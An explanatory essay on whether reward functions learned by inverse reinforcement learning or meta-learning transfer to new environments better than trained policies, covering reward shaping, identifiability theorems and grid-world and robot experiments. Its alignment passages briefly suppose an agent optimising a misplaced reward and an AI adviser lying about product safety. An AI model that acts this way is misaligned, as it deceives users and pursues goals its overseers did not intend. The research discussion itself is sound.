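# Do reward functions learned in varied simulated environments transfer to new settings better than trained policies?

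## What it means to transfer a reward function instead of a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a simulated maze, a board game or a road. At each step the environment is in some state (in a maze, where the walls and the agent are), the agent takes an action, and a new state follows. The environment's dynamics are the rule that determines how the state changes in response to actions. The reward function is a separate rule that gives a number for what has just happened, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total of those numbers. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

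Someone who has trained an agent in a simulator and needs one in another environment can move the policy and run it there, or move only the reward function and use it to train an agent there. The environment where the agent first learned is the source, and the new one is the target.

Training raises the return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. With a discount γ between 0 and 1, the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on give a return of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount. The reward function can depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the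 next state, and which of these it depends on matters a good deal for transfer.

### A corridor with three cells

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a row of three cells. It has two buttons, left and right. Each press moves it one cell in the labeled direction, except that pressing left in cell 1 leaves it there. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

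The policy "press right" reaches cell 3 in two presses, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One wasted press on the way lowers the return to 0.81.

If the wiring is swapped, the button labelled right moves the agent left and the button labelled left moves it right. This changes only the dynamics, while the cells, buttons and reward stay the same. The old policy keeps pressing right in cell 1, so the agent never leaves that cell and its return is 0. A new agent trained on the old reward in the rewired corridor learns to press left instead and gets a return of 0.9. The table gives the return for each possible press, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

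| Agent's position | Source: press right | Source: press left | Target: press right | Target: press left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Cell 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

The swap reversed which button the agent should press but left the reward of 1 for entering cell 3 unchanged. The intuition behind reward transfer is that a change in dynamics can make a policy wrong while the reward function stays correct. This example favors reward transfer by design, because the change in dynamics is the one that hurts the policy most, and the reward is both correct and state-only, meaning that it depends on the cell the agent reaches and not on the button it pressed.

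### Where learned rewards come from

A designer wrote the reward for the corridor by hand. Nobody knows how to do that for most tasks of interest, so researchers learn the reward in one of three ways.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recorded demonstrations by an expert, such as a driver merging onto a busy freeway. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that best explains what the expert did. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and treated it as the key issue. In the corridor, a reward function that subtracts 1 for each press of left would fit an expert who always presses right just as well as the true reward does. After the swap, it would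 train an agent to stand in cell 1 indefinitely.

People can also supply judgements instead of demonstrations. A user compares examples of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores. Leike, Krueger and colleagues built a research programme on this method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train an agent to do things they could not demonstrate.

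The remaining approach searches over reward functions and tests each candidate with a whole training run. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) start a randomly initialised agent on a task drawn from a distribution and let it learn from a candidate reward over a "lifetime" of many episodes. The candidate's score is the amount of true task reward the agent collects over that lifetime. An outer loop then adjusts the candidate, and a new agent starts from scratch. Only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next, so the outer loop selects for rewards that are good to learn from. Unlike IRL, this method needs the true task reward to score candidates.

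### The old claim for rewards

The case for transferring rewards is about as old as IRL. Ng and Russell wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward function, and not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) quotes the line in full. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL for a wider audience, leaves out the word "presupposition", which makes the claim read like a finding.

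"Succinct" is the easiest part to defend. Sapora and colleagues ask how one would predict drivers' routes through a road network. A policy has to specify a choice of road at every junction, and a separate set of choices for every destination. With 1,000 junctions, four roads at each, and any junction a possible destination, that comes to 4 million entries. A reward function needs one number for each road at each junction, 4,000 in all, and a planner can work out the route to any destination from those. (The planner does have to do the working out.)

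In the 1998 paper that introduced IRL, Russell argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy. According to Arora and Doshi, he reasoned that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy its dynamics are, will probably make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. He held that the same change leaves the reward function as good as it was. Arora and Doshi add that if the new environment has extra states, someone may only need to extend the reward function to cover them, but might have to discard the policy.

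This seems too strong. Suppose the corridor keeps its original wiring but each press goes the wrong way one time in ten. "Press right" is still the best policy in both cells, so no retraining is needed. A change in dynamics makes an optimal policy suboptimal only if it changes which action is best in some state. Russell's point is stronger in large environments, where noise can push an agent into states it never met in training and where its policy is little better than a guess. But how often a policy fails then depends on the particular change and the particular policy, and the argument from first principles doesn't settle it. The argument also doesn't establish that a *learned* reward is right in the target environment, since the fine for pressing left is also a reward function.

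### Better than which policy?

"Rewards transfer better than policies" can mean at least three things, depending on what happens to the policy.

The weakest baseline is a policy moved to the target environment without further training, as in the corridor comparison. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used this baseline in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they moved a wall in a maze and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a new agent on the learned reward in each altered environment but gave the policy no further training. A better result for the learned reward is real, but the comparison is uneven because only the new agent got to learn in the target environment.

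Fine-tuning the policy, which means continuing to train it in the target environment, removes that advantage but requires a reward to train on. If the true reward is available in the target, nobody needs a learned one. If it isn't, the policy has to fine-tune on the learned reward, so both the policy and the reward are transferred. The comparison is then between an agent that starts from the old policy and one that starts from scratch, both trained on the same reward.

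Which of them learns faster depends on how closely the new environment resembles the old one. In the rewired corridor, an agent that presses buttons at random needs 6 presses on average to reach cell 3 for the first time. An agent that starts from the old policy, and tries the other button only one time in ten, needs 110. In the original corridor, the same agent would need about 2.3. A neural network policy may also be unable to accept the new environment's inputs. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corridor-navigating robot that gets a better camera. The task is the same, but a typical policy is so tied to its input format that it needs full retraining.

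Meta-reinforcement learning trains policies to adapt. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual aim as an agent that, after training on many related tasks, learns a new one within a handful of episodes. In its example, the agent has to find a goal at an unknown point on a circle around it. MAML, a well-known method from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), searches for starting parameters that need only a little further training for a new task. With RL², another well-known method, the agent adapts without any gradient updates to its network, as *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) explains.

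An adaptive policy for the corridor can press right first and, if it is still in cell 1, press left from then on. It earns 0.9 in the original corridor and 0.81 in the rewired one, where it wastes one press. It needs no reward signal in the target. An agent could learn this policy by training on both wirings, which is the kind of variety that people hope will produce a transferable reward. For claims about varied simulations, the most important comparison is therefore between the learned reward and an adaptive policy trained in the same environments.

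The two options can also overlap, because a transferred policy may depend on having the same reward function in the new setting. Byrd and colleagues trained policies whose only input is the history of past rewards and actions. One of them learned on a flat, top-down racing game, where it reached 70% of the performance of a policy with full information. It then drove in a 3D rendering of the same track without further training. The transfer worked because the reward function was the same in both versions and gave an informative number at every step.

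### The price of learning again

Zheng and colleagues distinguish between knowledge of what an agent should strive for, which a reward function holds, and knowledge of how to act, which a policy holds. A reward function affects behaviour only slowly, through learning, while a policy affects it immediately. The researchers say they are not trying to show that rewards are the better place to store knowledge, since that probably depends on the task.

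The delay can be very long. If the corridor has twenty cells and every wrong press sends the agent back to cell 1, a competent policy needs 19 presses, while an agent pressing at random needs about a million (2²⁰ − 2) on average before it sees its first reward. The reward function is correct but very hard to learn from. Learning would be far easier if it also added a small amount for each cell gained and subtracted the same amount for each cell lost. Sapora and colleagues point out that standard IRL does not favour such helpful rewards, because its objective does not distinguish them from unhelpful ones that lead to the same best behaviour. As an example beyond toy problems, Leike and colleagues mentioned in 2018 that an agent could take weeks of real time to learn an Atari game. Fast simulators shorten that time, but a physical robot cannot be sped up in the same way.

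Besides taking time, learning by trial and error in the target means that the agent behaves badly there before it behaves well. A reward function that heavily penalises some disaster may teach the agent to avoid it only after it has happened a few times. A good simulator of the target would help, but anyone who has one could have trained a policy in it from the start. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) avoid new exploration by using fixed records of states and actions, from an expert in the source and from anyone in the target. Their method solves for the reward and the target policy jointly, as one system of equations, rather than first estimating the reward from the source record and then computing a policy for it. They tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment, a field where experimenting on patients is not an option. Their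 guarantees assume that the recorded data include the kinds of situation the new policy will lead to. Errors in the learned reward can also carry over into the target policy, and the joint solution reduces that effect without removing it.

### The alignment version

In AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users intend, cell 3 stands for something much harder to write down, such as not harming people or cooperating when cheating would bring an advantage. The hope is that searching across many varied simulations could find a reward function on which agents reliably learn to behave safely or prosocially. Developers could then freeze it and use it to train later agents in settings the simulations didn't cover. Because the reward is separate from the agent, developers can also swap in a more capable agent and keep the objective, which Leike and colleagues count as an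 advantage of reward modelling. But while the misplaced policy in the corridor fails by standing still, a misplaced reward trains a new agent to be good at whatever the reward happens to score in the target, and a more capable agent will be better at it.

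## Theory: when a reward learned in one environment is right in another

Ordinary IRL produces rewards very much like the penalty for pressing left, which fits the corridor expert's behavior as well as the true reward does. Most of the theory of reward transfer is about how to rule out such rewards.

### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

In 1999, Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada found a way to alter a reward function that leaves the best policies as they were. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to a next state s′, replace the reward r with

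r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves.

It is harmless because the extra terms cancel along a run, except for one that is the same for every policy. In a run that starts in s₀ and goes on to s₁ and s₂, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step is discounted by γ, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, the later potentials cancel in the same way, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the policies keep their order.

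This argument does not depend on the dynamics, so shaping is harmless in every environment. Fu and colleagues, citing the same 1999 paper, add that no other added term is safe unless one knows the dynamics. For runs that end, however, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set the potential of terminal states to zero, because the potential added when an agent enters a state is cancelled only when it leaves. If cell 3 had a potential of −2 and the other cells 0, entering cell 3 would give a reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent would do better to stay away.

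If the environment is fixed, a much wider range of rewards has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues worked out the full set of these rewards for a given environment. Each one can be constructed by choosing any value for each state, giving the best actions exactly the rewards that produce those values, and giving every other action any reward low enough to make it a worse choice. A flawless expert's behavior shows which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is than the others.

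Experts who make mistakes reveal more. Much of the theory therefore assumes an expert who takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Formally, the expert maximises the return plus a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for varying its choices. (The technical term is entropy regularisation.) Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived every reward that explains such an expert. If the expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), those rewards are

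r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

where v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries. The expert's habits determine n × (k − 1) of them, which leaves n free. In the corridor, the reward for two buttons in two cells has four entries, and two stay open however long anyone watches.

### A policy in disguise

Suppose an IRL method happens to use the corridor's optimal values as potentials: 0.9 for cell 1, 1 for cell 2 and 0 for cell 3.

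| Press in the source | Move | True reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in cell 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Left in cell 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Right in cell 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Left in cell 2 | 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

The best press now always gets a reward of 0, and a mistake gets a negative reward equal to what it loses in the long run. These rewards are the advantages of the actions. In the source environment, they are hard to improve on as a reward to learn from because, as Sapora and colleagues point out, an agent trained on them only has to look one step ahead.

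If the buttons are now swapped, the result depends on how the learner stored the four numbers. If it stored them by cell and next cell, moving from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 still carries no penalty, so a new agent learns to press left and reaches the goal. If it stored them by cell and button, pressing right still carries no penalty, but in the rewired corridor that keeps the agent in cell 1. Walking to cell 3 would bring a penalty of 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.261, so the new agent presses right forever. In this case the transferred reward leads to the same failure as the transferred policy would have, and requires extra training.

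Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics, and they give a three-state example with swapped actions that goes wrong in the same way. A learned reward can thus simply encode the expert's policy. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, setting v to zero everywhere leaves λ log π(a|s), which rewards doing whatever the expert tends to do, so a reward of this kind is always among the candidates.

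Some methods do learn the advantage. In adversarial IRL, a classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's while the learner trains to fool it. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier can no longer tell them apart. Fu and colleagues show that at that point, if the classifier's scoring function can depend freely on state and action, it equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the advantage.

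### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to forbid the reward from depending on the button. Fu and colleagues proved that this works under three assumptions. The true and learned rewards must both depend only on the state. The learned reward must reproduce the optimal behaviour of an entropy-regularised expert in the source. All states in the source must also be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The learned reward then equals the true reward plus a constant, and it is right under any dynamics on those states.

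The proof starts from the fact that two rewards that explain the same expert in the source differ by a shaping term, γ × (average of f over the next states) − f(s), for some function f. If both rewards depend only on the state, this difference cannot vary with the action, so f must be equal at the states that different actions lead to. The links connect all the states, so f is constant, and so is the shaping term. The theorem covers processes that never end, so suppose the agent returns to cell 1 after each visit to cell 3. Cell 1 leads to cells 1 and 2, and cell 2 leads to cells 1 and 3, so f must be the same in all three cells.

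Even a state-only reward can fail to transfer if the states are not all linked. For example, an agent on a chessboard might have to step to a neighbouring square every turn and receive a reward of 1 each time it visits one marked black square. White and black squares alternate, so they are never linked. With a discount of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1.11 from every black one leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because the two changes cancel over each pair of steps. But in a target environment where it can also stand still, a new agent trained on the altered reward will stop on a white square and receive 1 every turn. It will avoid the marked square, which now gives −0.11.

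Cao and colleagues also found a gap in the theorem. When outcomes are random, equal averages of f do not imply equal values of f. In the extreme case, the expert has only one available action, so an observer learns nothing from watching it, even if all the states are linked. Cao and colleagues showed that the link condition is exactly right if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state offers at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

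Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward which is right under all dynamics must be state-only. As they state it, for rewards that may depend on the next state, this is wrong: the corridor reward stored by cell and next cell is right under all dynamics and isn't state-only. The counterexample in their proof uses a reward on state and action, and for such rewards the claim does hold. (Take dynamics in which every button does the same thing. Under the true reward all buttons are then equally good, and under a reward that depends on the button they aren't.)

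Fu and colleagues also used the positive result to design their algorithm. They give the classifier a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The function h absorbs the shaping, and only g is transferred to the target environment. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant when the dynamics are deterministic, the states are linked and the true reward depends only on the state.

That leftover constant is harmless only if episodes never end. In the original corridor, reaching cell 3 ends the episode. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step makes stalling forever worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while walking straight to the goal is worth 1.28, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

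### How small a change can break the guarantee

Storing rewards by next state made the shaped reward work in the corridor. But Skalse and colleagues show that letting the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state creates a different problem. In the source, only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes affects behaviour, so a learner can move reward freely between outcomes as long as the average stays the same.

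Suppose pressing right in cell 2 works 90% of the time in the source and otherwise sends the agent back to cell 1. Add 10 to the reward when the press works and subtract 90 when it fails. The average change is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, so no demonstration in the source can reveal it. If the press works only 80% of the time in the target, the average change is 8 − 18 = −10, and a new agent never presses right in cell 2. Even a drop from 90% to 89% lowers the average reward by 1, enough to cancel the reward for reaching cell 3.

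They prove more generally that wherever the target's dynamics differ at all from the source's, for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the source data perfectly and has that average in the target. This holds for any data that can be computed from the long-run values of actions, including expert demonstrations.

The theorem shows that a bad reward exists, but not that a learning algorithm would choose it, and the bad reward needs larger values as the two environments become more similar. An algorithm biased toward small or smooth rewards would probably avoid such uneven ones, but transfer would then depend on that bias rather than on the data. Skalse and colleagues note that the problem disappears for rewards that don't depend on the next state, although rewards that depend on state and action can still encode a policy.

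Human comparisons can do better than demonstrations here. If people compare short fragments of behaviour, and their errors follow the assumed pattern exactly (fewer mistakes the bigger the difference), unlimited data determine the reward of every transition possible in the source environment. A corridor whose buttons misfire one time in ten contains every transition of the rewired corridor, so in theory this method would learn the right reward for the rewired corridor. Perfectly consistent judges would provide less information, because their choices reveal only which outcomes are better, not by how much. For example, they would rank outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3 in the same order as outcomes worth 0, 1 and 1.5, but an even chance of the best or worst outcome is better than a certain 1 only in the first case.

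### Watching experts in several environments

A reward for pressing right fits an expert in the original corridor, but it cannot also fit an expert in the rewired one, who presses left. Learning from both experts therefore rules it out, which is the main theoretical reason to hope that varied training environments help.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies the most favourable case, in which the experimenter can choose the dynamics. According to Cao and colleagues, suitably chosen environments then reveal a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. A simple example shows why control over the dynamics helps so much. Suppose the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, and the expert must choose between a third state for certain and a lottery that gives the best state half the time and the worst otherwise.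 The choice shows whether the third state is worth more than 0.5. Each further lottery halves the remaining range, so ten choices locate the value to within a thousandth. In a follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Singh and Nan Jiang aimed to generalise to new tasks. Earlier work with several environments had aimed only to imitate experts in those same environments.

Few people can change an environment however they like, so Cao and colleagues asked what can be learned about a reward from two given environments, each with an entropy-regularised expert pursuing that reward. Each expert's behaviour determines the reward except for a separate unknown function v, but the formula must give the same reward for both experts. If the environments differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant, even if it depends on actions.

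*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments differ enough. With n states there are 2n unknown values, n for each expert, and an equation for every combination of state and action. One constant always stays free, so the equations identify the reward if and only if 2n − 1 of them are independent. The original and the rewired corridor pass this test if the agent restarts in cell 1 after cell 3, because five of their six equations are then independent. In a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues found that watching two experts was enough to identify the reward when one moved randomly 20% of the time and the other 40%.

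Two experts who discount the future differently can be enough, even if the dynamics are the same. A single expert with a deadline can also be enough, under further conditions that Cao and colleagues give. For example, with one press left in cell 1, an expert maximizing the true reward has no reason to prefer either button, whereas one maximizing the advantages would still press right.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent and everything else. A bonus for every hour of north wind would change the return but never the best action, so a learned reward could include any such bonus and still fit the experts' behavior.

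A reward can transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from experts in two environments transfers to a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow the possible rewards further. They tested this on a 400-state grid with wind, learning a reward from four experts who each faced a different wind pattern. A fifth expert added no information, and the recovered reward, though it differed from the true one, trained an optimal policy under new wind. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, two experts faced random productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. They provided only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward, yet the recovered reward was good enough for shocks of size 0.6.

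Those results are encouraging for targets that resemble the sources in the right way. In all of them, however, the agent couldn't influence the wind. In a target where it could, a stray bonus for north wind would matter, and we couldn't have detected it from any of the sources. For the alignment hope, the main lesson seems to me to be that simulations can vary a great deal and still hold fixed the one thing that a later agent learns to control.

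The same ambiguity applies to rewards that an outer loop selects by fitness. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a policy leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the policy does. If fitness depends only on how trained agents behave, two rewards that train the same behaviour in every source environment get the same score. In practice, fitness also depends on how fast agents learn. This favours well-shaped rewards, and the best-shaped reward for a single source environment is that environment's advantage function. Selecting across environments with different dynamics counters this, because a reward that copies the policy for one environment does badly in the next.

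These results assume exact knowledge of the dynamics and the experts' policies. Two nearly identical environments can pass the independence test even though their experts behave so similarly that a modest sampling error hides the difference. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for errors in the estimated dynamics. With four actions and a discount of 0.9, the smallest relevant singular value, which measures how far the equations are from being redundant, must exceed about 2.5 times the error. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show by example that conditions that suffice with full access to the experts' policies can fail with finite data. They then derive transfer guarantees for rewards learned from a finite set of demonstrations.

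### What the theorems leave out

The theorems on several environments cover environments with the same states and actions. Skalse and colleagues point out that there can be no guarantee if the target contains states that the source never reached, and the learned reward in those states depends mostly on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. For example, if a fourth cell were added to the corridor, the old demonstrations would provide no information about its reward.

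Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features partly solves this problem. In the investment model, using three features from a firm's accounts made the reward exactly identifiable. If the features can also be measured in new states, the learned weights would give the reward there too. But someone has to choose the features, and the learned reward will omit any part of the goal they don't capture.

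Most of the theorems also assume that the new agent finds the best policy for the reward. Real training often falls short of this, which matters because a reward can rank the right policy first and a disastrous one second. Shaping preserves the whole ranking, but the broader set of changes that preserve only the best policies can change the rest of the ranking. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent. They also note that human demonstrators rarely fit either of the usual models, which assume that people act perfectly or make random errors of a particular kind.

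Adversarial training can cause a more specific failure. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that the final classifier, having recently trained on a nearly expert learner, can no longer score a beginner correctly. A new agent may therefore get wrong rewards from the first step, even in the source environment. To address this, they average over classifiers from different stages of training.

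The state-only results also have a limit, because some goals are about actions. Suppose a customer asks an AI adviser whether a product is safe, and buys it whatever the answer. A lie and an honest reply lead to the same purchase, so a reward that depends only on the purchase is the same for both. A designer could add the question and answer to the state, but when the state records actions, an action with a new consequence leads to a new state. In the rewired corridor, "in cell 1 after pressing right there" is a state that the source never produced, so nothing learned in the source determines its reward.

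Luo and colleagues instead let the reward depend on actions but try to remove the information that makes copying possible. Their method compresses the state and the action separately and trains the compressed versions to contain as little information as possible about the next state. The bound they rely on limits that information but doesn't guarantee that the resulting reward is the true one.

The results of Cao et al. and Rolland et al. allow goals that depend on actions, provided the experts pursue the same goal in environments that differ enough. Learning a reward for honesty would therefore require observing people who stay honest both where lying is profitable and where it isn't. Demonstrations from places where honesty is also the profitable choice fit a reward for profit just as well.

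## Experiments that move a reward and a policy to the same new environment

The theorems compare a learned reward with the true one, so they don't show how well a transferred policy would do in the same target environment. Few researchers have tested both. Most of the useful comparisons are several years old, because newer work on reward transfer tends to compare one way of moving a reward with another. Hao and colleagues, for example, compared their joint solution with the two-step one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of expert demonstrations needed to learn a transferable reward. The method cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable first estimate of the reward, then chooses the dynamics for further demonstrations to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

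*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) compares planning with an inferred reward in a new environment to reusing a policy cloned from the expert. The cloned policy could behave meaninglessly there, whether or not the starting state had changed. This illustrates how a transferred policy can fail, but the policy had no chance to learn in the new environment, and the older experiments measure more.

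### Reversed controls in a grid world

Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the alignment hope, because their reward and their policies both came from training on many randomly drawn tasks. The test environment is a room of 5 by 5 cells with three objects, A, B and C. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and an episode ends when it reaches an object or after 10 steps. Each object's value stays fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes, then changes for the next lifetime. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C therefore collects 0.25 per episode on average, while one that knows whether A or C is worth more, and goes to that object, collects about 0.40.

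In the first few episodes, the learned reward steers a new agent towards A and C and away from B. After that, it favours whichever of A and C turned out to be worth more.

The experiment compared new agents trained on this reward with policies from MAML and RL², the two methods for training adaptive policies. When the controls stayed the same, RL² did best. Both kinds of policy performed well from the start because they had already learned to move around, while the new agents began by moving at random. The new agents still did better than MAML overall and roughly matched RL² by the end.

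Then the researchers reversed the controls, as in the rewired corridor, so that left meant right and up meant down. New agents still learned from the reward, while MAML and RL² did poorly because their policies were heavily biased towards the original controls.

The comparison was fair to the policies in one respect, since neither they nor the reward had trained with reversed controls, and both policies had some means of adjusting. But every training task used the same controls, so checking which way a button moves the agent would never have helped. The result shows that these two policies couldn't handle a kind of change that was absent from their training, but it doesn't show that no adaptive policy can learn to handle reversed controls. The corridor policy that tries right and then left is a small counterexample to that broader claim.

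Two further tests had no policy to compare with the reward. In one, new agents with four extra diagonal moves learned from the reward. In the other, new agents learned from it using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, although the reward had come from training actor-critic agents, which adjust their policy directly. Zheng and colleagues say that the MAML and RL² policies cannot be applied in either case. This seems too strong for the diagonal moves, because the old policies could ignore them. No two cells in the room are more than 8 ordinary moves apart, so those policies could still reach any object within the 10-step limit.

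The change of algorithm doesn't compare the reward with a policy, because a policy that already acts well doesn't need a new learning algorithm. The result still matters to anyone who wants to give the same objective to a later agent that is built differently.

The learned reward function's dependence on the true reward limits how far the experiment supports the alignment hope. The function is a neural network with a memory, and its inputs include the true rewards the agent has received so far in its lifetime. It needs them because nothing else in the room shows whether A or C is worth more in that lifetime. When the researchers restricted the network to the current time step, performance dropped sharply. The learned reward still requires the true reward in the target, but it can guide the agent much better than the true reward alone. In a harder world where the agent must fetch a key before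 opening a box, agents trained on the true reward alone never learned to open one, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. But someone who can't measure safe behaviour in the target couldn't use this kind of reward there.

Zheng and colleagues say that rewards aren't necessarily a better place to store knowledge than policies. They describe their method as a special case of RL² that keeps the policy and the reward in separate modules, and they accept that this separation may not help if the agent's controls stay the same. The advantage they claim is that agents with different controls or learning algorithms can reuse the reward.

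### A blocked path and a robot with two working legs

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the learner had no access to the true reward, which makes the experiments harder and more relevant to alignment. The policy they moved without further training came from GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). Like adversarial IRL, GAIL trains a learner against a classifier, but it is designed only to copy the expert's policy.

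The route to the goal went around the left side of a wall in the source maze and around the right side in the target maze. Agents reached the goal consistently only with the state-only reward from adversarial IRL. The GAIL policy kept following the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the other test, researchers shrank and disabled the two front legs of the ant, a four-legged robot that had learned to run. Agents trained on the state-only reward learned to turn the ant to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original ant had run sideways. Over five runs, these agents scored 130.3 on average, against −58.8 for the transferred policy, which didn't move forward. Agents trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so those trained on the learned reward reached about 40% of that score.

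The choice of learned reward made as much difference as the choice between a reward and a policy. In the maze, agents trained on rewards from another adversarial IRL method, which scores whole runs instead of single steps, scored about −41. This was worse than the GAIL policy, which scored −29.9 without retraining. The method's rewards were poor even in the source environment. The experiments also supported the theory about rewards that depend on actions. In small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, a state-only reward led to optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed, while a reward that could depend on the action led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

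The GAIL policy was a weak baseline for the ant because it had no chance to learn to move without its front legs. A stronger test would have continued training the GAIL policy on the learned reward in the target environment. The experiment doesn't show whether that policy would have learned to crawl sooner than a new agent or been hindered by its old gait.

### When the untrained policy keeps up

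The same kind of policy, used without retraining, does much better when the environment changes less. Luo and colleagues tested their ensemble of classifiers on four simulated robots, including an ant, and changed gravity instead of the body. They drew 20 values between 5.3 and 18 metres per second squared (Earth's is 9.8) and picked one at random for each run. New agents trained on the ensemble's reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, and learned faster. Luo and colleagues claim only that the new agents' performance was "not lower" than that of the transferred GAIL policy. The new agents had to learn from scratch, in rounds of 10,000 steps each, while the policy needed no further training.

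When the researchers changed joint damping as well as gravity, the policy did much better than the learned reward on the ant. They suggest that the ant's large number of state and action variables made it hard to remove information about the dynamics from the reward. If they are right, the problem could get worse in richer environments, which matter most for alignment. They used at least three random seeds per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

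Most of the other learned rewards in this study were close to useless. Luo and colleagues measured how often a training update moved the learned return and the true return in the same direction. For their own reward, the share was 91% to 94%, depending on the robot. For the state-only reward of adversarial IRL, which had done so well on the disabled ant, it was 29% to 61%, where coin flips would give about half. (Luo and colleagues ran their own implementation of that method, and researchers don't always get the best out of a rival's.)

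The same training run can produce an excellent policy and a bad reward, and the contrast is sharpest for the ant. In the source environment, the GAIL policy matched the expert, with a return of 2,968 against the expert's 2,958. But the classifier that trained the policy pointed in the right direction only 26% of the time when it was later used as a reward in the target environment.

Luo and colleagues' method also has a weight that would be difficult to choose in practice. It controls how strongly the method removes information about the dynamics, and they set it separately for each robot, from 0.0003 for two of them to 1 for the ant. On one robot, a weight of zero gave a reward that worked in the source but was useless for training in the target. Source performance is therefore a poor guide to the right weight, and someone without the true reward in the target would have little else to base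 the choice on.

Some changes to an environment don't affect its dynamics. Byrd and colleagues swapped the colours in the image the environment produces, and over 50 trials their policies performed almost the same as before, with no retraining. This is expected, since those policies receive only past rewards and actions, never the image. A learned reward that takes images as input could fail the same test, because it may no longer detect the goal once it is recoloured. The policies' transfer still requires the dynamics to stay the same, and Byrd and colleagues matched the dynamics of the 3D version of their racing game to those of the 2D version.

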